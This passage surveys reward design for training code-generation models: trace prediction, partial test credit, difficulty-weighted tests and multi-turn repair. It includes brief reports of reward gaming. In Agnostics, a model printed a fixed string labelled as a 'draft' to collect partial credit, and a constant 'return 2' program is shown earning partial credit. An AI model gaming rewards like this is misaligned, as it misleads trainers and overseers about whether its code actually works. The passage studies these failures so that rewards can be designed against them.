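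Longer traces can be worse than shorter ones. Showing the traces of all failing tests, instead of just the first, reduced the number of BigCodeBench tasks solved from 299 to 261. *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (Haque, Babkin and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts containing a failing test with prompts that also contained its trace. The trace helped in only two of six combinations of model and dataset, both with GPT-4. On a set of student programs, it lowered GPT-4's share of correct fixes from 79.1% to 73.7%. Results were more consistent when GPT-4 condensed the traces first.

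*TraceCoder* (2026) uses separate agents to collect traces, analyse them and repair the code, and reports better results than Self-Debugging. The comparison is between whole systems, so the traces may not account for all of the gain.

Traces have also had mixed results as training data. In *Do Code Semantics Help?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on pairs of faulty and repaired programs, with traces in five formats. They concluded that traces were of limited use, though some of their comparisons are more favourable. On LiveCodeBench, Llama 3.1 scored 8.4% after training on the pairs without traces, and between 9.7% and 16.0% with them. But it had scored 27.3% before this fine-tuning, so adding traces recovered only part of the drop. For DeepSeek-Coder, training with four of the five formats led to lower LiveCodeBench scores than training without traces.

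## Rewarding a model for predicting what its code will do

Besides helping to locate bugs, traces can serve as an answer key. A trainer hides the trace and asks the model to predict which line runs next, what value a variable holds, or what the function returns on a given input. If the program is deterministic, running it gives the exact answer. The four questions below are about the faulty `second_largest`, and the first three use the input [5,3,4].

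| Kind | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow | What is `second` after line 3 runs? | 5 |
| Control flow | Which line runs after line 5 the first time? | Line 8 |
| Output | What does the function return? | 5 |
| Input | For which list does the function return 2? | [1,2,3], or any other list that works |

Whether line 3 is correct depends on how a correct line is defined, but the value of `second` after it runs is 5 regardless. A model that answers 4 to the third question has described what the program was meant to do instead of what it does.

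The labels are exact, but they apply to the steps of reading a program rather than writing one, so they don't identify which line of the policy's code is wrong. The training is meant to help indirectly, by making the model less likely to write a faulty line because it can predict what that line will do.

### ExecVerify: one score for a set of answers

Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, had a language model write small Python programs, ran them, and turned each trace into questions. A program yielded 7.8 questions on average, 3.2 about control flow and 4.6 about the values and types of variables. The model answers up to ten of them in the same response as its prediction of the output, and earns

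R = 2 × [(1 − α) × O + α × S],

where O is 1 if the output is right and 0 otherwise, and S is the share of the other questions answered correctly. With α = 0.5, the team's choice, this is simply O + S. A model that gets the output wrong and three of four other questions right earns 0.75. Input questions have no single correct trace, so they earn 2 if the model's input produces the required output and 0 if it doesn't.

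Training used GRPO with one reward per response, so the extra questions make the reward more fine-grained but don't apply it specifically to the answer that was wrong.

ExecVerify trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder first to imitate worked answers from a stronger model, then with the reward above. For comparison, it trained another copy with the same imitation stage and the same number of programs, but rewarded that copy only for predicting outputs and inputs. Averaged over seven measures of prediction, the base model scored 60.8%, the comparison model 76.3% and the ExecVerify model 80.8%.

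About two-thirds of that last gain came from questions about which line runs next, where accuracy rose from 51.4% to 73.0%. These questions closely resemble the ones used in training. On CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions, output prediction rose only from 83.5% to 85.6%, and input prediction fell from 84.3% to 81.0%. Rewarding one kind of question also mainly improved answers to that kind. When only questions about variables earned a reward, accuracy on next-line questions was 54.6%.

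### StepCodeReasoner: credit at each printed value

*StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each prediction its own reward. GPT-4o inserts print statements, called anchors, into a program after important assignments, after loops and before the function returns. It puts none inside loops, because the trace would become too long. The model being trained then reasons about each anchor in order and writes the value it expects the program to print there.

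Let rᵢ be 1 if the prediction at anchor i is right and 0 otherwise. The advantage for that prediction is

(rᵢ − group average of rᵢ) / (group standard deviation of rᵢ) + 0.3 × rᵢ × (1 + share of later anchors predicted correctly).

The first term compares attempts at the same anchor. The second gives a correct value more credit if correct values follow it. Suppose an attempt misses only the third of four anchors, and half the group gets each anchor right. The first prediction has an advantage of 1 + 0.3 × (1 + 2/3) = 1.5, and the third has an advantage of −1.

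The second term is never negative, so it rewards a correct value even when every attempt in the group got it right. It also credits a value for later successes that may not depend on that value. The team's benchmark results do not show the effect of each term separately, although the reward during training was higher with both.

Rewarding only the final answer left many intermediate errors in place. On CRUXEval, a model trained that way gave the right output 84.5% of the time, but only 66.3% of its intermediate values were right. With step rewards, the figures were 91.6% and 80.7%. Elsewhere the paper gives 88.0% for the first model's outputs, so the gain in final answers may be smaller. The team also tested whether GPT-4o could replace the interpreter as the judge of intermediate values. It judged 72.6% of them correctly, so its rewards would be noisy.

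Much of the improvement depends on the model writing out the values at test time. StepCodeReasoner averaged 91.1% on CRUXEval with the print statements and 84.8% when it had to give the answer directly. The second score is slightly below the 86.0% of CodeReasoner, an earlier model from Tang's group whose reinforcement learning rewarded only final answers. The step rewards seem to have taught the model to write accurate traces more than to predict results without them.

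### CodeRL+: questions from the model's own failures

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CodeRL+*, combined prediction with training on tests. (The method comes from a different team from the 2022 system CodeRL.) The policy writes programs, and the usual binary reward applies to them. Programs that fail then become questions: given the program and an input, the policy must state the final value of each variable. Its reward is

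correct values / all variables.

On [5,3,4], the faulty `second_largest` ends with `x` = 4, `best` = 5 and `second` = 5. If only these three variables count, an answer that gives `second` = 4 but gets the other two right earns 2/3. Questions like this make up 40% of each batch once enough failures have accumulated.

This design provides a training signal even when every attempt at a task fails, because each failed program supplies questions about its behavior that have exact answers. But those questions train the policy to predict what its failed programs do, and don't show it what a working program would look like.

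With the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy at predicting outputs on LiveCodeBench was 66.0% after GRPO with tests alone and 85.0% with CodeRL+. Results were worse when the questions covered only inputs and outputs rather than every variable, when they came from passing as well as failing programs, and when they were all prepared before training.

### Code World Model and where it fails

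Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025, *CWM*) learned from traces on a much larger scale, but without rewards for predicting them. Its training data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions. It learned to continue a trace by writing the next line to run and then the variables that changed, the way language models learn to continue any text. The finished model predicts 94.3% of CRUXEval outputs correctly.

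Rahmani examined the errors that remain when the model answers by writing out a trace. Besides traces that exceed the token budget, the main problem was strings, which made up 46% of the correct outputs on CRUXEval but 73% of the wrong predictions. In a controlled test, the model made no mistakes on chains of five operations on numbers, lists and other non-string types, in ten trials per type. With strings, accuracy fell from 75% for two operations to 25% for five.

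Rahmani attributes this to tokenization, which can split the same characters differently depending on the surrounding text. The separator `-.` is one token on its own, but that token doesn't appear in the tokenized form of `a-.-.b`, so the model may fail to find the separator there.

In a second test, programs rearranged the values of five variables up to 128 times. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, usually because the model wrote the wrong next command. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model still had the right values 90% of the time after 128 steps. It was therefore much better at updating variables than at identifying the next command, which is a reason to reward predictions of the next line as well as of values.

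### Whether better predictors write better programs

Each row of this table compares two models, the second of which had more training on intermediate states. The benchmarks differ between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Comparison | Predicting execution (%) | Writing code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues: output rewards, then with step questions | 76.3 → 80.8 | 54.9 → 57.1 |
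| *StepCodeReasoner*: CodeReasoner, then StepCodeReasoner | 85.6 → 91.6 | 62.6 → 64.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues: test rewards, then with questions about variables | 66.0 → 85.0 | 60.9 → 63.7 |
| Copet and colleagues: without traces, then with traces | 44.6 → 73.9 | 18.6 → 18.4 |

The ExecVerify result is the clearest evidence for step rewards. Both models then had a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which the reward was the share of unit tests passed. The model that had answered step questions scored higher on seven of nine measures of code generation. A model trained only on tests, without the prediction stage, scored 53.9%. Training on inputs and outputs added 1.0 point to that score, and the step questions added another 2.2.

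It is less clear how the step questions helped. Tang and colleagues give an example in which the task required at least one character of a string to reach a certain frequency, but the comparison model's code required every character to reach it. ExecVerify got this right. Tang and colleagues credit its better understanding of execution, but the comparison model's mistake looks more like a misreading of the task.

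StepCodeReasoner leads CodeReasoner partly because CodeReasoner's score declined. The untrained Qwen model scored 63.4%, and StepCodeReasoner improved on that by 1.4 points, which includes solving about three more HumanEval problems. The paper doesn't report generation results for its own model trained with final-answer rewards alone, so the contribution of the step rewards is unknown.

CodeRL+ produced much larger gains with other models and algorithms in Jiang and colleagues' full results. "Tests" means training with test rewards alone.

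| Model and algorithm | Writing: untrained | Tests | CodeRL+ | Predicting: untrained | Tests | CodeRL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 57.8 | 60.9 | 63.7 | 60.8 | 66.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen 7B, PPO | 57.8 | 54.3 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE++ | 57.8 | 56.2 | 63.3 | 60.8 | 58.7 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 30.9 | 30.9 | 42.1 | 40.7 | 26.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 33.5 | 33.5 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 28.0 | 34.9 |

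CodeRL+ gained the most over test rewards, between 7 and 11 points, where training on tests alone had not improved code generation or had made it worse. In the one row where test rewards worked, CodeRL+ added 2.8 points. Better prediction doesn't explain the gains well, since Llama improved by 11 points at writing code but ended up no better at predicting execution than before training. The prediction questions may have helped partly by making training more stable.

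Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the models' internal states contain information about the values that variables will take. A simple linear predictor recovered those values more accurately from the CodeRL+ model than from the GRPO model. This suggests that the CodeRL+ model represents more information about execution when it processes code, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information to choose what to write.

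Other results show large gains in prediction but almost none in generation. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, CodeReasoner raised Qwen's accuracy at predicting outputs from 60.8% to 78.5%, while its generation score went from 57.8% to 57.7%. Copet and colleagues varied the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model (last row of the first table). Adding traces improved output prediction by 29 points but left the share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified essentially unchanged. Adding records of agents working in repositories then raised that share from 18.4% to 22.1%.

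Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*. A model trained to write out the changed variables line by line reached 79.7% on CRUXEval output prediction, compared with 49.3% for a model trained to give the output directly. On a program that counts in binary, one of their models made 14,055 correct predictions in a row. They then mixed traces into ordinary training on code and tested how well the model generated code.

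| Training data | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 56.7 | 52.2 |
| With 5% traces of changed variables | 57.9 | 52.6 |
| With 10% traces of changed variables | 58.5 | 53.0 |
| With 10% single-step predictions | 53.7 | 53.0 |
| With 10% predictions several steps ahead | 56.1 | 51.4 |

The best mixture gained 1.8 points on HumanEval and the worst lost 3.0. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues conclude that traces offer little improvement in coding. *Do Code Semantics Help?*, by Wang and colleagues, has similar results for Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model. In one set of runs, the model scored 48.2% on HumanEval after training without traces, and 48.2% and 50.0% after training with two trace formats. Rahmani also cites work by Zhang, Defferrard and colleagues in which training on traces of human-written functions sometimes made models worse, perhaps because the models learned the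 format of a trace without learning how programs execute.

One possible explanation is that a model often has to write out a trace to benefit from this training, as StepCodeReasoner did on CRUXEval. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues had their models write programs without traces, so the models couldn't use the skill in the form they had practised. A model that reasons before it answers could trace its draft and correct mistakes before submitting it. But it would have to learn when to do this, and predicting the behaviour of finished programs doesn't teach that.

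Learning to predict what code will do might transfer better to writing code when the model is also rewarded for passing unit tests. ExecVerify and CodeRL+, which have the best evidence of transfer, both train on tests as well as on predictions. The trace experiments by Copet and colleagues and by Armengol-Estapé and colleagues used no reinforcement learning on tests, and their results were weaker. They also taught prediction by imitation instead of reward, so either difference could explain the weaker results.

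## Rewarding a draft for the share of tests it passes

The reward in ExecVerify's last stage of training is an example of partial test credit:

reward = tests passed / all tests.

The faulty `second_largest` passes three of its four tests, so it earns 0.75 instead of the 0 it gets under the binary reward. The trainer still computes the reward once, from the finished program, and gives every token the same advantage. Partial credit is intermediate only in that it divides the specification (the things the program must do), not the program text, so the 0.75 contains no information about line 3.

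The score is also a poor measure of how close a program is to being right. The right answers to the four tests are 2, 2, 2 and 4, so a program containing only `return 2` earns 0.75 as well.

### The easy-test bias

Partial credit can make a model worse because the optimiser compares each score with the group average. Suppose 90% of attempts pass each of the first three tests and 20% pass the fourth. The average score is then

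(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.725.

A draft that passes only the three easy tests scores 0.75. That is above average, so training makes the draft more likely even though it is wrong.

A group of ten attempts with these pass rates might contain two correct programs, seven that pass only the easy tests, and one that passes nothing. GRPO would give them these advantages:

| Draft | Number in group | Binary reward | Partial credit |
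|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all four tests | 2 | +2.00 | +1.05 |
| Passes the three easy tests | 7 | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| Passes none | 1 | −0.50 | −2.78 |

Partial credit halves the advantage of the correct drafts and gives the faulty ones a small positive advantage. If no draft had passed the fourth test, nine drafts would score 0.75 and one would score 0. The binary reward would then give no gradient, while partial credit would give each of the nine faulty drafts an advantage of +0.33.

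Easy tests are common in training data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRPO*, counted a test as easy if more than 80% of attempts made before training passed it. Easy tests made up more than half of the suite for 69% of CodeContests problems, and more than 90% of the suite for 58%.

### Changing the formula

One simple remedy is to widen the gap between the rewards for a partial pass and a full one. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) gives a draft a reward of 1 if it passes every test and otherwise 0.6 times the share it passes. The faulty draft then gets 0.45, below the group average of 0.515, so training discourages it.

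*RefineRL* (2026) runs the tests in order and squares the share passed before the first failure. This gives the faulty draft 0.56, also just below the average of 0.59. But the reward depends on the order of the tests, so the draft would earn 0 if [5,3,4] came first.

Both formulas rely on a correct program in the group to raise the average. When no attempt passes the fourth test, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale, and the faulty drafts get +0.33 again.

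*MiMo* (2025) borrows the scoring of the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants earn points for subtasks. It sorts tests into difficulty groups by how often several models pass them. Under its strict scheme, a program earns a group's points only if it passes every test in that group and in all easier groups. Under the soft scheme, each test a program passes earns an equal share of its group's points. Suppose the three easy tests are together worth half the points and the hard test is worth the other half. A draft that passes the hard test but fails one easy test earns 0 under the strict scheme and 0.83 under the soft one.

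### Comparisons with the binary reward

The most careful comparison is by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models with each reward and kept all other settings the same. They also trained one of the models with each reward using RLOO, an algorithm that resembles GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the results, in per cent, on 403 held-out problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode.

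| Model and algorithm | pass@1: binary | pass@1: partial | pass@16: binary | pass@16: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit made little difference to pass@1 except with Qwen3, where it lowered the score. It lowered pass@16 in all four rows, by about seven to nine problems. With GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned faster at first under partial credit, but the binary run caught up. Partial credit also did not lead the model to solve a new set of problems. On the training set, its two GRPO runs had the same result on 97% of tasks, with 52 solved only under the binary reward and 45 only under partial credit.

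Two variants did no better. Giving harder tests more weight, following *MiMo*, reached 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16. Using partial credit for the first third of training and the binary reward after that reached 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using the binary reward throughout.

To find out why, Li and colleagues took 392 tasks on which every attempt in a group had failed. They applied one small update based on partial credit, then measured how much the probability of a known correct solution had changed. The change was close to zero. Within a group, some attempts pushed the model towards the correct solution and others pushed it away, so their effects largely cancelled out.

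One task is to compute a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries in the original grid, modulo 12345. One attempt multiplied everything into a single huge integer and divided it by each entry. It passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, so it received a large advantage. Another attempt had a sounder approach with a logical error, but passed fewer tests and was penalised in training.

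A language model then sorted the failed attempts into near misses and dead ends, such as programs that used the wrong algorithm or ran far too slowly. In 36.5% of the 318 tasks that had both kinds, the best dead end passed more tests than the best near miss. In 57.4% of all 392 tasks, at least one dead end had a positive advantage while a near miss had a negative one. The 57.4% figure is less certain, because it fell as low as 21.5% with other judging prompts and another judge model.

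*Magistral* (2025) reports that a model trained with partial credit scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench after 250 steps than one trained with the binary reward, and suggests that rewarding incorrect programs gives the model a false signal. *X-Coder* (2026) uses partial credit on the expectation of faster convergence, but does not compare the two rewards.

Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) also chose partial credit in *Klear-Reasoner*, arguing that a program that fails only on unusual inputs still contains something worth learning. They removed every problem with fewer than 16 tests, because wrong programs pass small test suites more easily. Reinforcement learning raised their 8-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench version 5 from 58.5% to 61.6%, but the training also covered mathematics, so the gain can't be attributed to partial credit alone.

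In *Agnostics* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit partial credit that was too easy to earn. It received a reward of 0.2 for any program that ran without error but gave a wrong answer, and it sometimes collected this reward by calling its answer a "draft" and printing a fixed string such as "0". It solved fewer problems than the version trained without this credit. In the running example, `return 2` would exploit partial test credit in the same way.

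*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in practice, recommends a graded reward when every attempt scores zero, and the binary reward once the model sometimes succeeds. It also advises testing a reward on hand-written good, bad and nearly correct answers before training, which would expose the `return 2` problem. The advice about graded rewards is plausible, but the two-stage experiment by Li and colleagues doesn't settle it, because their models could already solve many of the training problems.

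### VeRPO: weighting tests by difficulty and rarity

VeRPO, which appeared in January 2026 and which its authors later revised, tries to remove the easy-test bias while keeping partial credit. It recalculates the value of each test for every group of attempts. If ρ is the share of drafts in the group that pass a test, the test's weight is

w = exp(−2ρ) / (density of tests with similar pass rates).

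The numerator falls from 1 for a test that no draft passes to 0.14 for one that every draft passes. The density is a smooth count of the tests whose pass rates are close to ρ, including the test itself. A draft's partial reward is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes.

In the running example, the numerator is 0.165 for each easy test and 0.670 for the hard one. The three easy tests have a density of 3, so each is worth 0.055. A correct draft earns 0.836, while a faulty draft that passes only the three easy tests earns 0.165, which is now well below the average of 0.283 in the group of ten.

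Weighting by difficulty alone would also have put the faulty draft below average here, at 0.496 against an average of 0.580. But if the suite had nine or more easy tests with the same pass rate, the faulty draft would be above average again. Dividing by density prevents this because all the easy tests together then count for about as much as one.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the point with a suite of 100 easy tests, which 95% of drafts pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20% pass. Draft A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Draft B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

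| Scoring rule | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by difficulty | 13.5 | 10.85 |
| Weighted by difficulty and density | 0.135 | 0.41 |

Only the last rule ranks draft B higher. B may not be closer to a correct program, though, since it fails half of the easy tests.

The weights cannot remove the bias when no draft passes the hard test. In that version of the running example, the faulty drafts earn 0.165, above the average of 0.149, so training still favours them slightly.

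VeRPO therefore adds a separate reward for passing the full suite. It subtracts the group average from each reward and adds the two results, without dividing by the standard deviation. The model may write up to four drafts per attempt. Each draft earns its own partial reward, and the full-suite reward shrinks by 5% with every draft used. (How to share credit between successive drafts is a question for multi-turn repair.)

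The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 contest problems with an average of 104 tests each. With binary rewards, 60% to 70% of groups gave no gradient, while VeRPO kept that share mostly under 25%. The table shows pass@1 on CodeElo, a set of problems from the Codeforces contest site, after training with several drafts per attempt.

| Reward | CodeElo (%) |
|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 31.61 |
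| Raw share of tests passed, alone | 29.41 |
| VeRPO without partial credit | 34.68 |
| Raw share plus full-suite reward | 35.75 |
| VeRPO's partial credit, alone | 37.62 |
| VeRPO | 40.44 |

VeRPO beats standard GRPO by 8.8 points, or by about three when the partial credit is removed. Those three points presumably come from its other changes, such as the smaller reward for using more drafts and the different normalisation. Adding the unweighted share of tests passed to that stripped-down version gains 1.1 points, while adding the weighted credit gains 5.8, so the weighting seems to matter more than the density of the reward.

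The figure for the raw share alone is less certain than the others. It is 29.41 in the revised paper but 33.36 in the first version, which would put the raw share above the binary reward rather than below it.

AceCoder, which takes its dense rewards from a learned reward model with 7 billion parameters, was the only baseline that collapsed during training. It collapsed after about 190 steps when the model being trained wrote several drafts per attempt, but not when that model wrote only one. The binary reward stayed stable in both settings.

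VeRPO beat the binary reward by an average of 3.13 points across six benchmarks when the model could write several drafts per attempt, but by only 1.26 points when it could write one. The experiments of Li and colleagues are closer to the single-draft setting, so their results conflict less with VeRPO's than the CodeElo figures suggest. Li and colleagues also used difficulty weights without a density correction or a separate full-suite reward.

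### Graph Credit: no credit beyond the prerequisites

VeRPO treats tests as independent items that differ only in difficulty. In a larger project, one part of the work may depend on another, and a test of the first part can pass even though the second is missing. *WEAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) builds tasks from two to eight related pull requests (sets of changes that developers proposed to a repository). The agent has to make all the changes together. A graph hidden from the agent records the dependencies between the pull requests.

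To link tests to components, the system undoes one pull request at a time in the finished repository. If a test fails only when one particular pull request is missing, it belongs to that component. Graph Credit then scores each component as

credit = the smaller of its own share of tests passed and the lowest credit among its direct prerequisites.

A component without prerequisites keeps its own share, and the task's score is the average over components. In one of the paper's examples, an agent rewrites a shared utility that two other modules use:

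| Component | Prerequisite | Tests passed | Own share | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shared utility | None | 4 of 6 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| B: main module | A | 5 of 6 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| C: second module | A | 2 of 6 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Whole task | – | 11 of 18 | 0.611 | 0.556 |

The cap lowers only B, whose score was higher than that of the utility it relies on.

A more extreme case has a chain of four components: a new database column, the code that exposes it, an interface that sends it out, and a web form. The agent completed only the last two. The seven tests for those components passed because the tests used a stand-in for the database. The agent therefore passed 58.3% of all the tests, but its Graph Credit was 0. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, the share of tests passed exceeded Graph Credit by an average of 10.5 points.

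Li and colleagues also used Graph Credit in training, where it made up half of the reward. The reward also included smaller terms for solving the whole task and for the share of tests passed, and a penalty for breaking existing behaviour. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and tested it on 300 tasks.

| Reward | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 9.0 |
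| Binary | 9.7 |
| Share of tests passed | 10.7 |
| Full reward without Graph Credit | 11.0 |
| Full reward | 12.7 |

Here even plain partial credit beat the binary reward, which fits the idea that partial credit helps most when full success is rare. But the gap is three tasks, and Graph Credit itself accounts for five. Training with the full reward also used a curriculum that moved from simple graphs to complex ones, and without the curriculum the score was 11.7%. The paper describes the curriculum only for the full reward, so part of its lead over the simpler rewards may come from the order of the tasks.

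Graph Credit also depends on an accurate graph. The system infers a dependency when two pull requests change the same functions, settings or other code elements, and it treats the earlier one as the prerequisite. When experts checked this method on 30 repositories, only 38% of its 50 highest-scoring links were real dependencies. A false link can cap the credit for work that did not depend on the supposed prerequisite.

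## Feedback on each draft in multi-turn repair

Partial credit is a way to grade a single draft. In multi-turn repair, the model writes a complete program, reads test results or an error message, and writes the program again, up to some limit. Each turn (a draft and its feedback) is a convenient step, because a computer can always run and grade a complete program.

Test results have two uses here. The model reads some of them before its next draft, and the trainer turns some of them into a reward. A model can read feedback on every draft but earn a reward only for the last, or earn a reward for every draft without reading any results. Suppose a model repairs `second_largest` in three drafts:

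| Draft | Program | Tests passed | Feedback the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original | 3 of 4 | [5,3,4] should give 4, not 5 |
| 2 | Line 10 becomes `return xs[-1]` | 2 of 4 | [1,2,3] should give 2, not 3 |
| 3 | Line 10 restored, line 3 becomes `second = float("-inf")` | 4 of 4 | All tests pass |

Draft 2 returns the last number in the list. This passes the test that the model had just read about, but breaks two others.

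### RLEF: one reward for the last draft

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama models on programming-contest problems with up to three drafts per attempt. The model receives results from only a few public tests. Once a draft passes them all, or the drafts run out, the system also runs a set of private tests. The reward is +1 if the last draft passes every test and −1 if it doesn't. Because the private tests stay hidden, the model can't earn the reward by copying expected outputs into its next draft. The only other reward term is a −0.2 penalty for a response without valid code, added because early models sometimes wrote invalid code in the drafts before the last.

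Training uses PPO, but the value function makes only one prediction per turn, at the start of the turn, so every token in a draft gets the same advantage. If the return is 1 and the prediction before draft 2 is 0.2, draft 2 gets an advantage of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, even though it made the program worse.

The table shows the percentage of CodeContests test problems solved with three programs per problem. The model wrote the programs either independently or as successive drafts with feedback.

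| Model | Training | Independent programs | Drafts with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One draft per attempt | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RLEF | 9.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | One draft per attempt | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before RLEF training, feedback made little difference, and the models often resubmitted the same code. After training, feedback raised the small model's score by 6.5 points and the large model's by 9.8.

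To test whether the trained models were using the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with the results of a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The models then repaired errors much less often. Their pass@1 fell, but pass@10 fell only slightly. Some of the benefit of multiple drafts therefore comes from trying a variety of programs, which doesn't require useful feedback.

### μCode: recovery in one step

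RLEF's final reward doesn't show which drafts helped. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega et al., 2025) argues that a trainer doesn't need this information. Whether a program is correct depends only on the task and the program, so an ideal policy could write a correct program after any history, however bad. The paper calls this property one-step recoverability.

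Let R(x, y) be 1 if program y solves task x and 0 otherwise. The advantage of writing y, compared with the best possible draft, is

A*(s, y) = R(x, y) − max R(x, y′),

where s is the history so far and the maximum is over all possible programs y′. For a solvable task, this is 0 for a correct draft and −1 for a wrong one. A bad draft can therefore cost at most one unit of reward, no matter how many turns follow. In tasks without this property, one early mistake can spoil every later step. A model that imitates an expert with error ε per turn can then fall behind by an amount proportional to εT² over T turns. With one-step recoverability, the bound is proportional to εT.

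Credit can therefore be assigned to each draft separately. Draft 2 in the example gets no credit for the success of draft 3. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the revised VeRPO paper, makes the same simplification because every draft is run against the full test suite.

The μCode method uses this property to replace reinforcement learning with imitation:

1. The model writes up to three drafts for each training problem.
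2. A verifier, which is a second model, learns from test results to score correct programs above incorrect ones. It sees the problem and one program, but no earlier drafts.
3. For each problem, the verifier picks the highest-scoring program among all the drafts collected so far.
4. Fine-tuning teaches the first model to write that program after every recorded history for the problem.

The cycle then repeats. If draft 3 of `second_largest` scores highest, the model learns to write that draft when given the task alone, the task and draft 1, or the task and drafts 1 and 2.

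The main comparison is with Multi-STaR, which trains the model to imitate whole dialogues that ended in a correct program. The figures are percentages of problems solved within three turns. In the last two rows, the model writes five candidates per turn, and public tests and the verifier are used to choose among them.

| Method | 1B: MBPP | 1B: HumanEval | 8B: MBPP | 8B: HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
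| Untrained | 38.9 | 29.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 |
| Multi-STaR | 36.7 | 33.5 | 57.7 | 59.8 |
| μCode | 37.9 | 35.4 | 62.3 | 57.9 |
| Multi-STaR, five candidates | 47.9 | 39.6 | 68.6 | 63.2 |
| μCode, five candidates | 50.7 | 41.7 | 68.8 | 62.2 |

With one candidate, μCode beat Multi-STaR in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark. But compared with before training, the small model did worse on MBPP and the larger one solved about four fewer HumanEval problems. With five candidates, the larger model barely beat Multi-STaR on MBPP and did slightly worse than it on HumanEval.

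Jain and colleagues found that the small model did worse when it imitated correct programs chosen using real test results than when it imitated programs chosen by the learned verifier. One-step recoverability would justify either method, so it doesn't explain this difference. Part of the gain seems to depend on which program the verifier selects. The training set had only 374 problems, and the team cautions that the results may not hold for larger models or other languages.

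### Whether real models recover in one step

The argument for one-step recoverability is about an ideal policy, which would not need feedback because it could write the correct program the first time. A real model often needs several drafts, and a wrong draft can still be valuable if it leaves less work for the next turn.

Feedback on each draft matters more for long programs. Suppose a program has 50 parts and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A fresh draft is then completely correct about 0.5% of the time. But if an earlier draft got 45 parts right and the feedback identifies the other five, rewriting only those five succeeds 59% of the time. The earlier draft raises the chance of success more than a hundredfold, yet a binary reward for its own correctness would be 0. A reward based on the share of tests passed might give it some credit.

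*COBALT* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested a method based on one-step recoverability on contest problems. It recorded dialogues of up to three drafts, cut them off at different turns, and used GRPO to train the model to write only the next draft. The reward was the share of hidden tests that draft passed. It kept only dialogues that contained a correct program, which favours histories from which the model can recover. Even from these histories, the trained model's next draft had a hidden-test pass rate of only 25%, compared with 13% for the recorded drafts.

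The gain also depended on how often the dialogues for a task had reached a correct program. The last two columns show the percentage of tasks solved.

| Dialogues that reached a correct program | Before COBALT | After COBALT |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| 25–50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |
| 50–75% | 52.2 | 68.5 |
| Over 75% | 87.4 | 92.6 |

The method helped in every group but left most of the hardest tasks unsolved. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one more draft may not be enough when the feedback is misleading or the model has misunderstood the task. Contest solutions are also fairly short, so these results may overstate how well models recover on longer programs.

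On LiveCodeBench, COBALT raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 34.7% after ordinary single-draft training to 37.9%, or about six more problems solved. The team also reports higher scores than earlier multi-turn methods, including one with only a final reward, but says differences in training data and settings prevent a controlled comparison.

### What each reward pays for

Using the share of tests passed as the score, the three drafts of `second_largest` could earn these rewards:

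| Reward | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the last draft | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Each draft's own score | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Change since the previous draft | – | −0.25 | +0.50 |

The final-only reward treats draft 2 as a success. The improvement reward is the only one that makes its reward negative.

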